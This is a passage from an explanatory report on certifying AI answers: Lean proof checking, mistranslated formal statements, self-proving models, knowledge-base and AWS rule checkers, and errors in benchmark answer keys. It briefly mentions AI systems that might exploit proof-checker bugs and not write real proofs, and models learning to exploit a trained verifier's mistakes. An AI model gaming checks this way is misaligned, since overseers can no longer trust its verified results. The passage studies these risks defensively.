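The filtered system g answers 600 questions, all correctly, and abstains on 400. For 100 of those 400, f gave the right answer but no valid certificate. If f were always wrong, g would still satisfy the guarantee, but it would abstain on every question.

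With a sound checker, f can safely retry the remaining 400 questions, since any answer the checker accepts will be true. Retrying is dangerous if the checker is even slightly unsound. If it has a 1 percent chance of accepting each wrong answer, independently each time, a system that makes 100 wrong attempts at a question has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one accepted.

The filter helps with the claims about mayors only if someone already has evidence. A certificate for "Jones was mayor" would have to be something like an archive record, and the checker would need a way to verify that the record is genuine and correct.

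### How Lean checks a proof

For a mathematical statement, the certificate can be a formal proof. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers usually do the checking because there are so many steps, and Lean is the most popular program for it among mathematicians.

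In Lean, every statement is a "type", or category of expressions, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. A program called the kernel works out the proof's type and accepts the proof if that type matches the statement. *Lean* (Subramanian, 2026) describes this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel serves as V, and an AI system can serve as f. A sound kernel will reject every flawed proof the system produces. However, the system may fail to find a proof of a true statement, and some true statements have no proof.

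People writing Lean proofs can build on Mathlib, a shared library that, according to Hales, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. Until recently, people had to write formal proofs by hand. Hales reports that the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days.

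### Three proofs from late 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, there is a constant c above 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for formulas with n variables. 3-SAT is the version of SAT in which each condition joins three variables or their negations with "or". Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the new algorithm's running time, whose exponent grows in proportion to n log log n / √(log n). As a fraction of n, this exponent shrinks towards zero, so it eventually falls below cn for any c above 0.

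OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound than its paper, but that bound still refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result. He also calculated that the paper's algorithms try every possibility for any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. The theorem is therefore true, but the algorithms don't solve any practical formula faster.

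On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the conjecture P ≠ NP. The result concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. The determinant adds some products of the entries and subtracts others, while the permanent adds them all. The determinant of an n × n grid needs at most polynomially many additions and multiplications in n. For the permanent, Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic proved a lower bound of exp(k(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant k. This equals n^(k(log n)^(1/3)), and since that exponent grows without limit, the bound eventually exceeds any polynomial. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Aaronson writes that the accompanying Lean proofs certify the results well beyond the standard a journal would normally demand.

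The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a particular function, was proved in the same week. Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, confirmed that the proof was correct, on four grounds. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, which is part of Mathlib. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools had confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement, and several proof checkers had accepted the proof.

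*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that one independent checker processed the full proof in under 28 minutes. It also reports that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. The axioms need checking because anyone can declare a new one in Lean, and a theorem is easy to prove from an axiom that assumes it. Comparator, a tool available on Lean's package index, Reservoir, therefore takes a list of permitted axioms along with the required theorem and the proposed proof.

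All of this relies on the kernel being sound. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that the number of bugs found in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers spiked in 2026 because AI models had become very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner has not seen one do so without being asked. Lean's developers already recommended running several independent checkers, in the hope that they would not share a bug. Breitner built con-leche, a checker with a proof that, assuming standard set theory, it never accepts a false theorem. Con-leche was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

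Even the best AI systems fail to solve many problems. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI's AI solved fewer than 10 percent of the problems given to it for a release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. Not all of those papers came with Lean proofs, so the share with a formal guarantee was smaller still. AI systems have done better on known theorems. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) contains 50 theorems from a leading journal, and by 2 October AI systems had produced accepted Lean proofs of 40. The lack of accepted proofs for the other ten is not evidence that those theorems are false.

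### Whether the formal statement matches the English one

A proof checked in Lean establishes the formal statement, which may differ from what the mathematician meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right. The faulty version states that a^n + b^n ≠ c^n for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. In Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3, so the statement is false and no sound checker will accept a proof of it.

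That mistake leads only to an abstention. Other mistakes can lead Lean to accept a proof of the wrong statement. If the statement also required a to be less than 0, which no natural number is, it would be true only because it applied to nothing. Lean would accept a very short proof, and a careless reader might think the proof confirmed Fermat's theorem.

People wrote and reviewed the Lean translations of the 50 journal theorems by hand, and then AI models searched them for mistakes. The models found no significant problem with 32. For 11, or 22 percent, the translation contained an error that the human reviewers had missed. The other 7 theorems were false as published because each left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. The researchers fixed the errors before releasing the dataset, and nobody has found another since.

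The same paper reports 511 corrections to FormalConjectures, a collection of 3,604 formal statements. These figures don't give an exact error rate, because one statement may need several corrections and some errors may remain undiscovered.

*Beyond Compilation* (2026) studies how well AI systems translate 227 statements from four mathematics textbooks. Human judges helped evaluate the translations, but a majority of them accepted at least three that Lean showed to be unfaithful. A separate two-stage review, which used a language model in its first stage, missed about one in six of the errors that people had confirmed.

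A proof may also be correct but cover only part of a paper. According to the Xena post, OpenAI supplied Lean code with 290 of the theorems in its October release, but for about 38 of them (13 percent) the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.

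*What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents LeanTrail, a tool that matches the results in a paper with the corresponding Lean code. The researchers tested it on 98 items from three projects, using language models to judge each match. Gemini 3.8 Flash sometimes rated partial translations as more complete than they were. GPT-6 Sol rated some faithful translations as partial, which is a less dangerous mistake. The paper recommends that a person confirm any match before relying on it. Google DeepMind gives a similar warning on *Formal Papers*, its online collection of AI-written formalisations.

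A person can't always check quickly that a formal statement means what it should. The Xena post describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that depends on more than 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib. It also discusses the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom proved with AI. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what that theorem means, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones. The strongest evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system could prove the theorem from them. This is reasonable evidence against a random slip, which would probably have made such a delicate theorem false. But a slip that made the theorem easier would not have stopped the proof.

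*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) points out that the kernel gives mathematical certainty at only one step of a longer process. Before that step, someone has to choose a problem and translate it, and both can go wrong. Many experts can read the statement of a single famous theorem, but the work of translating a region of inputs depends on how people describe the region. The template "What is a + b?" needs only one translation, which covers every pair of numbers. If users may ask anything in their own words, each question needs its own translation, and the filter guarantees only that an answer is true of the translated question.

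### Code that passes its tests

When a user asks for a program, the output y is a program, and T(x, y) = 1 only if y works on every input it might receive. Most programmers check this by running tests. A test for a sorting program might check that it turns 30, 10, 20 into 10, 20, 30.

Passing this test is much weaker evidence than a proof. A program that always returns 10, 20, 30 would pass it. Random tests would expose that program immediately, but a program that fails on one input in a million has a 99.9 percent chance of passing 1,000 random tests. If the expected outputs are right, a test suite is complete, because a correct program always passes, but it is not sound, because an incorrect program can pass too.

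The tests also need an oracle, since someone has to supply the expected outputs. A wrong expected output causes the same problem as a wrong entry in the table of mayors. A proof covers every input without a list of expected outputs, but it still requires a correct specification. For example, if a sorting specification requires only that the output have the same length as the input and never decrease, a program that returns a list of zeros can satisfy it.

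A programmer can have a program output a certificate each time it runs, and block any result whose certificate fails a check, instead of proving that the program always works. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* calls this "selfish" verification because it fully validates only the runs that occur. A user still doesn't know in advance whether the next run will succeed.

### Models trained to prove their own answers

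In 2024, Noga Amit and colleagues proposed self-proving models, which learn to give an answer and then prove to a fixed verifier that it is correct. For example, suppose a model answers that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18, and adds that 18 = 4 × 252 − 5 × 198. The verifier checks the equation and checks that 18 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide the right-hand side, which equals 18, so no common divisor can be larger than 18.

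The verifier may also ask follow-up questions, in what computer scientists call an interactive proof. Such a verifier often makes random choices, so it may accept a false answer by chance. If the chance of this is at most one half and the verifier repeats the procedure 40 times independently, the chance that it accepts a false answer every time is below one in a trillion. Over a million questions, the chance of accepting even one false answer is then below one in a million.

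*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises the two guarantees that self-proving models offer. The first is soundness, which has to hold against every prover, so even a system designed to deceive the verifier can rarely get a false answer accepted. The second is the model's ability to convince the verifier, which is only an average over some distribution of inputs. In the filter, soundness limits false answers on every input, and the average describes how often g answers.

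A model with a high average success rate can still fail on every input of a particular kind. Suppose a model convinces the verifier for 95 percent of the million pairs of numbers from 0 to 999. The 50,000 pairs it fails on could include all 28,224 pairs of primes, in which case someone who asked only about primes would never get an answer. To guarantee an answer for every pair, someone would have to run the model on all of them or prove something about the network itself, as in the earlier sections.

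Self-proving models also need a verifier that people have designed for the task. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that this limits them to problems for which someone can write a verifier, and studies trained networks as verifiers instead. Trained verifiers could extend the approach to questions without known certificates, but the filter's guarantee would then require a proof that the trained verifier is sound. A model trained to convince such a verifier may also learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes.

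*Trust but Verify* (2026) uses ordinary language models as both prover and verifier. The prover has to justify its answer in small steps, which are easier to check than the whole answer. In classical theory, further rounds of questioning make errors exponentially rarer, but the paper acknowledges that its verifier may not meet the conditions for this. On subjects near the limit of its ability, a language model may reject valid arguments or miss flaws in bad ones. The paper therefore doesn't claim formal soundness, and tests instead whether the verdicts tend to separate reliable answers from unreliable ones. This test requires questions whose answers are already known.

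## Checking answers against formal knowledge bases

A checker for claims about mayors needs recorded facts, because logic alone cannot verify such claims. A formal knowledge base stores facts, such as "Jones was born in 1902", in a form that a program can reason with. It also contains rules for deriving new facts from the stored ones. A program called an inference engine applies these rules.

For example, suppose a knowledge base contains two facts and one rule.

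- Jones was born in 1902.
- Jones became mayor of Milltown in 1950.
- Anyone born in year b who takes office in year y is either y − b or y − b − 1 years old at the time.

Jones was therefore 47 or 48. Neither fact mentions an age, but the engine can now produce the question "Was Jones over 40 on becoming mayor?" and its answer, "yes". It can also sort other statements about Jones into three groups.

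| Statement about Jones on becoming mayor | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Jones was over 40 | Entailed | 47 and 48 are both over 40 |
| Jones was under 40 | Contradicted | Neither 47 nor 48 is under 40 |
| Jones was 48 | Not decided | The answer depends on Jones's birthday, which the knowledge base lacks |

An inference engine is sound if everything it derives follows from the facts and rules. If those facts and rules are also true, every entailed statement is true and every contradicted one is false. The engine is then a partial oracle that never gives a wrong verdict but cannot decide some statements.

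### What a missing fact means

Designers of knowledge bases have to decide how the engine treats a statement that it can neither derive nor refute. Such a statement is false under the closed-world assumption and unknown under the open-world assumption.

Suppose 100 people have been mayor of Milltown and the knowledge base lists 90 of them. A tester asks whether each of these 100 people and each of 1,000 other residents was ever mayor.

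| Assumption | 90 listed mayors | 10 unlisted mayors | 1,000 other residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed world | "Yes" | "No", which is wrong | "No" |
| Open world | "Yes" | Not decided | Not decided |

The closed-world engine makes ten mistakes. If a chatbot correctly names one of the unlisted mayors, the engine rejects its answer. The open-world engine makes no mistakes, but it leaves 1,010 of the 1,100 questions unanswered, including 1,000 that the closed-world engine gets right.

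The closed-world assumption works well for a railway timetable because the railway company lists every train it runs. If the timetable shows no train at 3:10, there isn't one. The assumption works badly for a list of mayors compiled from surviving records, which may be incomplete. A designer can also apply it to only part of a knowledge base, for instance by declaring the list of mayors complete from 1900 onwards and leaving earlier years open. This requires evidence that the list includes every mayor since 1900.

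### Drowzee's questions from stored facts

In *Drowzee*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) used a knowledge base to write test questions for language models. They collected 1,647,206 facts about 54,483 people, places and other things from Wikipedia and Wikidata, a public database of structured facts. They then derived further facts with Prolog, a programming language for logic. One kind of rule reverses a relation, so "X is bigger than Y" gives "Y is smaller than X". Another chains facts together, so anything in Kyoto is also in Japan. Composite rules combine several steps. Templates turn the derived facts into questions, and a language model improves the wording. Prolog returns "yes" for a query it can derive and "no" for any other, because it treats whatever it can't derive as false (the closed-world assumption).

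One question was whether General Dmitry Karbyshev and Louis Bernacchi had taken part in the same war. Both served in the First World War, so the answer is "yes". A small Llama 2 model also answered "yes", but in its explanation, Karbyshev, who died in 1945, was born in 1960 and fought in the Chechen wars.

To catch such cases, Drowzee examines the explanation as well as the answer. It extracts the facts in the explanation and compares them with those behind the expected answer. It divides the number of items the two sets share by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined, and reports a hallucination if the result is below 0.8. A failure does not prove that anything in the answer is false, because by the published formula, a model that gives both expected relations and adds a third that is also true scores 2/3 and fails.

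Li and colleagues put 7,200 questions to six models and reported hallucination rates from 24.7 percent for GPT-4 to 59.8 percent for the worst model, with ChatGPT at 42.1 percent. They counted refusals as correct, so a model that declined every question would have had a rate of zero. All six models are now obsolete, and these rates are only of historical interest. About half of the hallucinations came from faulty reasoning and about 40 percent from wrong facts. That breakdown is rough, because GPT-4 sorted the hallucinations and was right in only about 71 of the 100 cases that people checked.

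The evidence for the accuracy of Drowzee's verdicts is also limited. The researchers chose the 0.8 threshold using 270 responses, and with that threshold Drowzee classified all 270 correctly. They estimated its accuracy at 99.6 percent using Laplace's rule of succession, (270 + 1)/(270 + 2). But a threshold chosen to fit 270 responses will probably do a little worse on new ones. In another comparison, on 100 manually verified cases, Drowzee was right every time, while four other methods scored between 82 and 97 percent.

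Much of the same team extended the method to questions about time in *Detecting LLM Fact-conflicting Hallucinations Enhanced by Temporal-logic-based Reasoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025). The extended method stores events with their dates, such as the Victorian era from 1837 to 1901. One question asks whether, starting from 1800, the Victorian era comes within 40 years. The engine moves the start of the era back by 40 years, so the answer is "yes" for any starting year from 1797 to 1901, including 1800. Nine models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, had hallucination rates from 16.7 to 39.2 percent on questions of this kind.

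The 2025 paper proves that these rules for time are sound and complete, however many of them a question combines. But in the theorem, "history" means the set of stored facts, so the proof would still hold if the knowledge base wrongly had the Victorian era starting in 1873 instead of 1837.

### Sampling questions from a knowledge graph

Knowledge bases can also help estimate how often a model is right over a set of questions too large to run in full. *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2024) does this with a method first called QuaCer-C and later renamed LLMCert-C. It uses knowledge graphs, which store facts as a network in which each link is a relation between two things. The method has four steps.

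1. Pick a random path through the graph, such as one that links a drug to a disease it treats and to another disease for which it is unsafe.
2. Turn the path into a multiple-choice question, such as "Which drug treats disease B but is contraindicated for disease A?"
3. Add a text about each item on the path. In the harder version, also add distracting texts and shuffle the order.
4. Ask the model, and count the answer as right if it matches the end of the path.

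They repeat this 250 times and calculate a 95 percent confidence interval for the probability of a right answer. Because the prompt includes the relevant texts, the method tests how well a model reads rather than what it remembers. The latest version has a title that describes this better, *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2026).

The table gives the earlier paper's average lower and upper bounds for 50 sets of general questions from Wikidata and nine sets of medical questions.

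| Model | General | General, with distractions | Medical | Medical, with distractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80–89% | 64–75% | 97–100% | 92–98% |
| GPT-4o | 80–89% | 62–74% | 97–100% | 85–95% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 30–41% | 22–33% | 43–56% | 39–52% |

The models are old, but the table shows why a fixed list of plain questions can overstate a model's performance. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 87 percent on such a list of general questions, above its upper bound of 75 percent with distractions.

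Chaudhary and colleagues bound a probability instead of trying to prove that a model is always right, because failures are easy to construct for language models.

The calculation is simplest when a model makes no mistakes in the sample. If its true error rate is e, the chance that it answers all n independently chosen questions correctly is (1 − e)^n. For an error rate of 0.6 percent and 500 questions, this is about 5 percent. So after 500 questions without an error, a tester can state with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 0.6 percent. Over the million sums of two numbers from 0 to 999, that still allows almost 6,000 wrong answers. To lower the bound to one in a million, the tester would need about three million random questions without an error, while checking every sum once would take only one million.

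The bound is also an average over the questions that the program draws, so the errors could all be on one kind of question, such as questions about small towns. A model tested on all 59 sets has 59 intervals, and at this confidence level up to three of them, on average, may miss the true value.

Even with unlimited samples, the test would measure only how often the model agrees with the graph. *Lumos* (2025) describes a similar test, in which each medical question asks for a drug that treats one disease but is unsafe for another, and offers one right answer and three wrong ones. The program picks the wrong answers from drugs that the graph doesn't list as meeting both conditions. This is a closed-world assumption, which treats any link missing from the graph as false. If the graph lacks a true link for one of those drugs, the question may have two right answers, and a model that picks the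 unlisted one is marked wrong.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, sells a service that checks chatbot answers against a company's written rules. A customer uploads a document such as a staff handbook, and language models convert it into variables and logical rules. In AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, one rule is

if isFullTime is true and tenureMonths is greater than 12, then eligibleForParentalLeave is true.

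The customer gets a report that links each rule to sentences in the document. The report also includes scores from 0 to 1 for how much of the document the rules cover and how faithfully they represent it.

Suppose an employee writes, "I'm full-time and I've been here for 18 months. Can I take parental leave?", and the chatbot answers "yes". Several language models separately translate this exchange into two premises, isFullTime = true and tenureMonths = 18, and one claim, eligibleForParentalLeave = true. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once, then compares the claim with the rules. The service can return seven kinds of result.

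| Result | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| VALID | The claim follows from the premises and rules | The exchange above |
| INVALID | The claim contradicts them | The chatbot answers "no" to the same employee |
| SATISFIABLE | The claim could be true or false | The employee doesn't mention working full-time |
| IMPOSSIBLE | The premises or rules contradict each other | The employee claims to be both full-time and part-time |
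| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | The translating models disagree | "I've been here a while" |
| TOO_COMPLEX | The input is too long or complicated | A very long answer with many claims |
| NO_TRANSLATIONS | Some or all of the text matches no variable | A remark about the weather |

The first three correspond to entailed, contradicted and not decided. IMPOSSIBLE has to be separate because every claim follows logically from a contradiction. Without it, the solver could "prove" any answer to an employee who had contradicted themselves.

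The solver makes the open-world assumption, which can surprise people who write rules. Suppose the chatbot tells a full-time employee with six months' service that they are eligible. The rule above grants leave to people with more than 12 months' service but doesn't deny it to anyone else. If that is the only rule, the result is SATISFIABLE rather than INVALID. Most readers of a handbook would assume that nobody else is eligible, but the policy needs a second rule to exclude them.

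Amazon has described the guarantee in different ways. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) promised "verifiable proof" that a response is accurate. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) announced the general release with guarantees that responses follow "defined business rules and domain knowledge". The documentation, AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, makes the narrower claim that answers are "provably consistent with your policy". A solver can justify only this last claim, and a VALID answer may still be wrong if the handbook behind the policy is out of date.

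The documentation also warns that translation "may contain errors", but it gives no error rate. Secondary reports repeat a figure of 99 percent accuracy, and independent tests are hard to find. Customers can test a policy on their own questions before using it. The service only reports its findings, so the customer's application has to decide whether to block an answer.

To guard against mistranslation, AWS calculates a confidence score, the share of translating models that agree. Customers can set a minimum score, and a higher minimum gives fewer but more reliable verdicts. The models can still all make the same mistake. If an employee writes "13 weeks" and every model records tenureMonths = 13, the confidence score is 1.0, and the solver proves that someone who has worked there for three months is eligible. To prevent such errors, AWS advises customers to describe each variable in detail,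 including its units.

A VALID result also covers only what the variables can represent. In an example from AWS, a student claims that a fake doctor's note allows them to submit homework late. If no variable represents whether a note is fake, the claim may be found VALID. The service will probably list "fake doctor's note" as untranslated, but someone has to read that list to catch the error.

### How a valid derivation reaches a false answer

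Suppose someone swaps two digits and enters Jones's year of birth as 1920. The engine now derives, through valid steps, that Jones became mayor at 29 or 30. It therefore rejects the true statement that Jones was over 40 and proves the false one that Jones was under 40.

Wikidata contains some errors of this kind. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a 2026 work that tests models on obscure facts, used Wikidata for part of its answer key, then checked many of those answers against Wikipedia and primary sources and made four corrections. In one case, Wikidata gave the founding year of Makran Medical College as 2015, while Wikipedia gave 2017. The audit also removed questions whose official answer credited a sculpture to the foundry that cast it, so that a model would have been marked wrong for naming the sculptor.

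Overall error rates are harder to find. *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs* (2024) puts Wikidata at about 1.5 billion statements and describes "a small portion" of the data in knowledge graphs as erroneous. If that portion were one in a thousand, Wikidata would contain 1.5 million errors. Errors also accumulate when a derivation combines several facts. If each stored fact has an independent 99 percent chance of being right, the chance that all the facts in a five-fact derivation are right is about 95 percent.

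Facts can also become false after someone has entered them correctly. Li and colleagues give the example of the novelist Haruki Murakami, who has not won the Nobel Prize but might one day, which would make a stored "no" wrong. Adding dates helps, because "Jones was mayor on 1 May 1950" stays true after Jones leaves office, while "Jones is mayor" doesn't. But someone still has to add new facts, and until they do, a closed-world engine would treat the claim that Jones's successor was mayor as false.

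Shared names cause another kind of error. "Atlanta is in Georgia" and "Georgia is in the Caucasus" are both true, but an engine that treats the two Georgias as one place will derive that Atlanta is in the Caucasus. Wikidata avoids this internally by giving every item its own number, but a program that checks ordinary text still has to match each name to the right number. If two men called Jones lived in Milltown, the program may combine one man's birth with the other's career.

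Inference rules can produce false statements from correct facts. The 2025 version of Drowzee allows a symmetric rule, which swaps the two sides of a relation, for relations that are noun phrases. That suits "sibling", but the paper also lists "place of birth" as a noun phrase. From the fact that Barack Obama's place of birth is Honolulu, the rule would infer that Honolulu's place of birth is Barack Obama. The method therefore depends on someone choosing suitable rules for each relation.

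Translating between logic and English introduces errors in both directions. In one of the paper's examples, the engine derives that Crohn's disease and Huntington's disease can share symptoms. The program then generates a question about whether the two diseases have different symptoms, with "no" as the expected answer. But two diseases can share one symptom and differ in many others, so a model that answers "yes" may be right. Lean translations of journal theorems also contained mistakes, even after people had checked them by hand.

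Companies usually have no official logical version of their documents to check a translation against. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) addresses this problem for medical devices by having a language model translate each requirement several times. If the translations differ in meaning, the requirement itself may be ambiguous, and a person can rewrite it.

Some recent systems use derivations to decide when to answer. *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (2026) presents one that breaks a complex question into smaller lookups, searches for evidence on each, and answers only if logical rules derive the final answer from the accepted evidence. This is a version of the filter that turns unproved answers into abstentions. The final decision doesn't use a language model, but it can still be wrong if the accepted evidence is wrong.

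*PAGR* (2026) describes another such system and acknowledges that this kind of guarantee involves little, since a system that emits only certificate-checked facts "trivially emits only certified facts". A sound inference engine proves that an answer agrees with the knowledge base. To conclude that the answer is true, someone also has to establish that the facts and rules behind it are true, that the names refer to the right things, and that the translation is accurate.

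A derivation does make that work easier, because it shows which facts and rules the answer depends on. A person who doubts that Jones was over 40 has to check only two facts and one rule, even if the knowledge base contains millions of other facts. The rule is simple arithmetic, but checking the facts means consulting the birth register and the town's records.

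## Human judges, answer keys and other models as sources of truth

Most tests of truthfulness compare a system's answers with an answer key instead of deriving the correct answers from rules. An answer key is a fixed list of questions with the answers that people accept as correct. It contains only a small part of the truth function T, because it covers only the questions it lists.

A current example is AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues explain in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a program writes questions with short, exact answers from published sources, then revises or drops the ambiguous ones. The model under test has no search tools, and its instructions are to answer only if it is confident. A second model grades the answers. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, and the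 reference answer is 24.8. An answer of 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. The test's best-known figure is

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

This formula excludes correct answers. The rate is the share of a model's failures that are wrong answers, so a rate of 50 percent doesn't mean that half of the model's answers are false.

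In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1, which revised questions that turned out to be ambiguous or wrong. *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 3,000 private questions for this version. The next table uses results from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The counts for Claude Opus 5.5 follow from its hallucination rate and its net score of 48, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

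| Model | Hallucination rate | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65 | about 17 | about 17 |

Opus gets more questions right than either Gemini model but gives far more wrong answers. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol. In the original 2025 test, a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth among 36 models, with a net score of 0.

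These figures describe 3,000 questions that the test's designers selected for difficulty. The questions are not a random sample of what people ask, so the percentages don't apply to everyday use.

### Errors in answer keys

The people and programs that write answer keys also make mistakes. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues had an algorithm flag suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets and paid people to check them. In 2021, they estimated that at least 3.3 percent of labels were wrong on average across the ten sets, a figure *Jais 3* (2026) cites. For MMLU-Redux (2024), Aryo Gema and colleagues had experts recheck 5,700 questions from the general knowledge exam MMLU, and estimated that about 6.5 percent of the exam's questions contained an error.

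Recent audits have found both much higher and much lower rates. *Jais 3*, a paper on a family of Arabic language models, had three leading AI models review suspect questions in Arabic tests. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard, expert-vetted questions. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) ran five copies of an AI auditor on a test of medical calculations. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) rechecked statistics exam questions that almost every model had missed. For *MIRROR* (2026), one of the researchers inspected a sample of labels that language models had produced.

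| Audit | Questions | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| *Jais 3* | 69,168 | 3,634 removed (5.3%) |
| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | 99 | 16 reference answers incorrect or unphysical (16%) |
| *Scalable Stewardship* | 1,047 | 279 labels probably wrong (26.6%) |
| *Beyond Accuracy*, high school exam | 25 multiple-choice | 2 wrong keys (8%) |
| *MIRROR* | 420 | 1 wrong label (0.24%) |

The rates aren't directly comparable. *Jais 3* also removed items with a faulty question or faulty options, and its removal rate ranged from 0.6 percent for a test of Arab culture to 18.2 percent for a medical one. The 26.6 percent comes from an AI auditor. Physicians agreed with the auditor in all seven cases they reviewed, but that result is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with an auditor that is right only 65 percent of the time.

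Expert vetting hasn't prevented high error rates in the hardest subjects. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30 percent of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam were probably wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) has since revised the exam systematically, and Artificial Analysis now uses a refined version with 1,000 questions.

Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, traces wrong labels to older datasets that test designers had copied without checking. Item response theory, a method from exam research, estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker. One warning sign of a faulty question is that strong test-takers miss it and weak ones get it right. Of the questions Land's method flagged, 81 percent were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3 percent of the others.

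Looking for errors where models disagree with the key is efficient, but it can't find a mistake that the models share with the key. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected test of questions about long documents, acknowledges that the error rate of the whole test remains unknown, because its corrections come from questions where one system's confident answer didn't match the key. For about 95 more questions, a capable system disagreed with the key but the reviewers couldn't prove the key wrong, so they left it unchanged.

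An audit can also leave the facts unchecked. Human reviewers approved 149 of 150 items for *MisleadQA* (2026), which tests models with misleading texts. They were told to assume that the source facts were correct, so they checked only whether the texts supported the intended answers.

### Why a key with 3 percent errors can't certify a 1 percent error rate

If a test has 1,000 questions, each with exactly one right answer, and the answer key is wrong on 30 of them, a system that answers every question correctly will score 97 percent. A system that scores 100 percent has repeated the key's 30 mistakes, so 3 percent of its answers are false.

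Now suppose a system disagrees with the key on only 10 questions, for a measured error rate of 1 percent. Even if the key is wrong on all 10, the system still repeats the key's other 20 mistakes, so at least 20 of its answers are false. If the key is right on all 10, the system has made those 10 mistakes as well as the key's 30, for a total of 40.

If the measured error rate is m and the answer key's error rate is k, the true error rate on the test lies between |m − k| and m + k.

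| Measured error rate | True error rate, if 3% of the key is wrong |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3% |
| 1% | 2% to 4% |
| 3% | 0% to 6% |
| 5% | 2% to 8% |

So a measured rate of 1 percent against this key shows that the claim of 1 percent is false. A longer test with the same share of errors gives the same limits, and only a better key narrows them. To certify an error rate of 1 percent this way, m + k has to be at most 1 percent.

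The scores also become unreliable for comparing the best systems. A system that scores 97 percent may be perfect, while one that scores 98 percent may have learned some of the answer key's mistakes.

### Independent programs that fail together

A tester without an answer key can compare the program's outputs with those of a pseudo-oracle, a second, independently written program, and investigate every difference. If each program is wrong on 1 percent of a million inputs and their failures are independent, both are wrong on only about 100 inputs. But if they fail on the same inputs, both are wrong on 10,000, and the comparison misses every input on which they give the same wrong output.

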